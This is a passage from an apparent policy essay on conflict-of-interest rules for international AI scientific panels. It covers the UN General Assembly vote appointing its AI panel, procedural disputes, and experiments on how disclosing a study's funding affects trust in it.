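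IPEN asked governments to delete or heavily cut a procedure for protecting commercial secrets. Neither the IPCC nor the equivalent body on biodiversity has such a procedure, and a panel that reviews published research has little need for one. An AI panel that could not promise confidentiality would probably see fewer unpublished test results, unless it had legal powers like the EU's.

When the plenary met in Geneva in February 2026, members agreed on only 12 of 50 rules of procedure and never adopted an agenda, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). This delayed the conflict-of-interest policy. The main obstacle was a contest for seats on the panel's bureau, in which Russia refused to accept a vote that its candidate might lose. Some of the difficulty also concerned outsiders, including a suggestion that two-thirds of the members should have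 to agree before an observer could speak.

Eighteen months after its creation, the panel still has no agreed rules on conflicts of interest. Its chair called an informal meeting on the rules in Bangkok in October, and representatives of 90 members attended. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* announces an online session on the results for 14 December 2026, to prepare for a resumed plenary.

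An IPEN scientist argues in the group's *UN chemicals panel talks end with little progress* that going years without such a policy "really hurt" the IPCC's credibility. That may be right, but the United States left the IPCC even though the panel has had a policy since 2011 and had given the US a say in every line of its summaries. Governments may need to see a good policy before they accept a panel, but having one does not guarantee that they will.

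### The vote on the UN's AI panel

The General Assembly appointed the UN's AI panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

*UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members, and said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Secretary-General Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates,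 but this does not explain why they preferred one candidate to another.

None of the reported American objections concerned company influence. Four panel members worked for large US technology companies, but their presence didn't win the American vote. Replacing them with academics wouldn't have won it either, as far as anyone can tell, because the main objection was to the UN doing this work at all. A better procedure could have met only the complaint about selection, for example by publishing the criteria and the reasons for each appointment.

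Ukraine did raise a conflict of interest when it abstained because of the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. A rule against employees of AI companies might have excluded him, since the bank develops its own AI model. But Ukraine's concern was evidently with the Russian state, and it might have objected in the same way to a professor at a Russian state university.

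Other governments accepted the panel but said what their trust in it would depend on. The UK's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The EU and a group of other countries said in a statement that independence was essential to the panel's legitimacy. Developing countries, including China and Iran, spoke mainly about having their needs and experience represented. An advisory forum could help meet that demand if it gave seats to people from poorer countries, but it would not satisfy a government that wants its own scientists among the authors.

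### Experiments on trust

Doctors trust a study less when they learn that a company paid for it, even if the study is good. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs to 503 American internists, of whom 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or nobody as the funder.

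The doctors were more willing to prescribe drugs that had passed rigorous trials. But the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe were also about half as high for a company-funded trial as for a government-funded one (odds ratio 0.52, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.71). If 60% of doctors would prescribe after a government-funded trial, that ratio implies about 44% would after an identical company-funded one. The effect of company funding was similar for rigorous and sloppy trials.

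Some suspicion of sponsored drug studies is reasonable, because they reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies. But people who discount all sponsored studies equally, whatever their quality, discard sound evidence. An AI panel that relied on a developer's uplift study could face the same reaction, even if the developer had run the study carefully.

Adding other partners does not seem to remove the suspicion. In *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships* (2017), Besley and colleagues asked people about a proposed research partnership on genetically modified food or trans fats, with a random combination of partners from a university, a government agency, a campaign group and a food company. When the company was included, 77% of participants said something negative about the partnership, compared with 28% when it was not, even though most of the combinations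 with the company also included at least one of the others. This is the closest evidence on how the public might see a mixed panel, and it favours separation. But these partnerships would produce new research, and people may judge a panel that reviews existing work less harshly.

Disclosure can lower trust without making advice any less biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students, some of whom guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. Others, who had seen the jar up close, advised them. The experimenters paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones, and told some of the guessers how their adviser was paid:

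| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The guessers discounted the advice more heavily once they knew about the conflict, but the advisers exaggerated by another $4, and the final guesses were higher. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or they may have expected the guessers to discount the advice and tried to compensate.

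The students who advised a stranger about coins had no reputation to lose, so panel members would probably behave better than they did. Still, the result casts some doubt on ICC's claim that disclosure and serving in a personal capacity are enough to ensure impartial work. It also casts some doubt on the EU's reliance on declarations for interests that its ban on jobs and contracts doesn't cover.

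Later experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people sometimes follow advice more after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest, even though they trust it less. They felt pressure to comply because rejecting the advice would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A panel member who announces a conflict to her colleagues in person could put the same pressure on them. A secretariat could reduce it by circulating the declarations before the meeting and letting members vote by secret ballot, although secret ballots make it harder to check who has abstained.

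### Gaining one audience and losing another

Separation probably makes conclusions more acceptable to EU judges and to members of the public who hear how the panel works. It most obviously risks losing the support of industry bodies such as CCIA, ICC and Cefic. But trade associations have an interest in asking for more influence, and their requests do not show that companies would withhold evidence or ignore findings if refused. Giving them access does not guarantee acceptance either. Monsanto sent an observer to IARC's meeting on glyphosate and still attacked the verdict.

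Trust may also depend on what the panel concludes. If a panel that includes Google and Meta employees reports that models are safe, many readers will suspect the employees of bias. If the same panel reports a serious danger, the employees' agreement makes the warning more convincing, because they had a reason to resist it. Reassurances from an independent panel are easier to believe, but a company can dismiss its warnings as the work of people who have never built a model. A mixed panel could therefore be more persuasive when governments most need to act, provided the employees on it don't weaken the warning first.

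A survey experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would show people the same short finding about a model, randomly varying whether it was a warning or a reassurance and whether it was written by independent experts alone, independent experts advised by a separate forum, or a panel that included company scientists. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who accept the finding would require about 1,560 people in each of the six groups, or about 9,400 in all. Officials and company staff would need separate surveys because their reasons for trusting a panel may differ from the public's, but there may be too few of them to detect anything but large effects.

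Surveys don't measure what ministries or companies actually do. Researchers could follow the EU and UN panels for several years and record which findings governments cite when they restrict a model, which requests for evidence companies answer, and which decisions judges annul. The two panels differ too much for a comparison of totals to be fair. Researchers would learn more by following cases where both panels report on the same danger, and by asking officials who used one report why they set the other aside.
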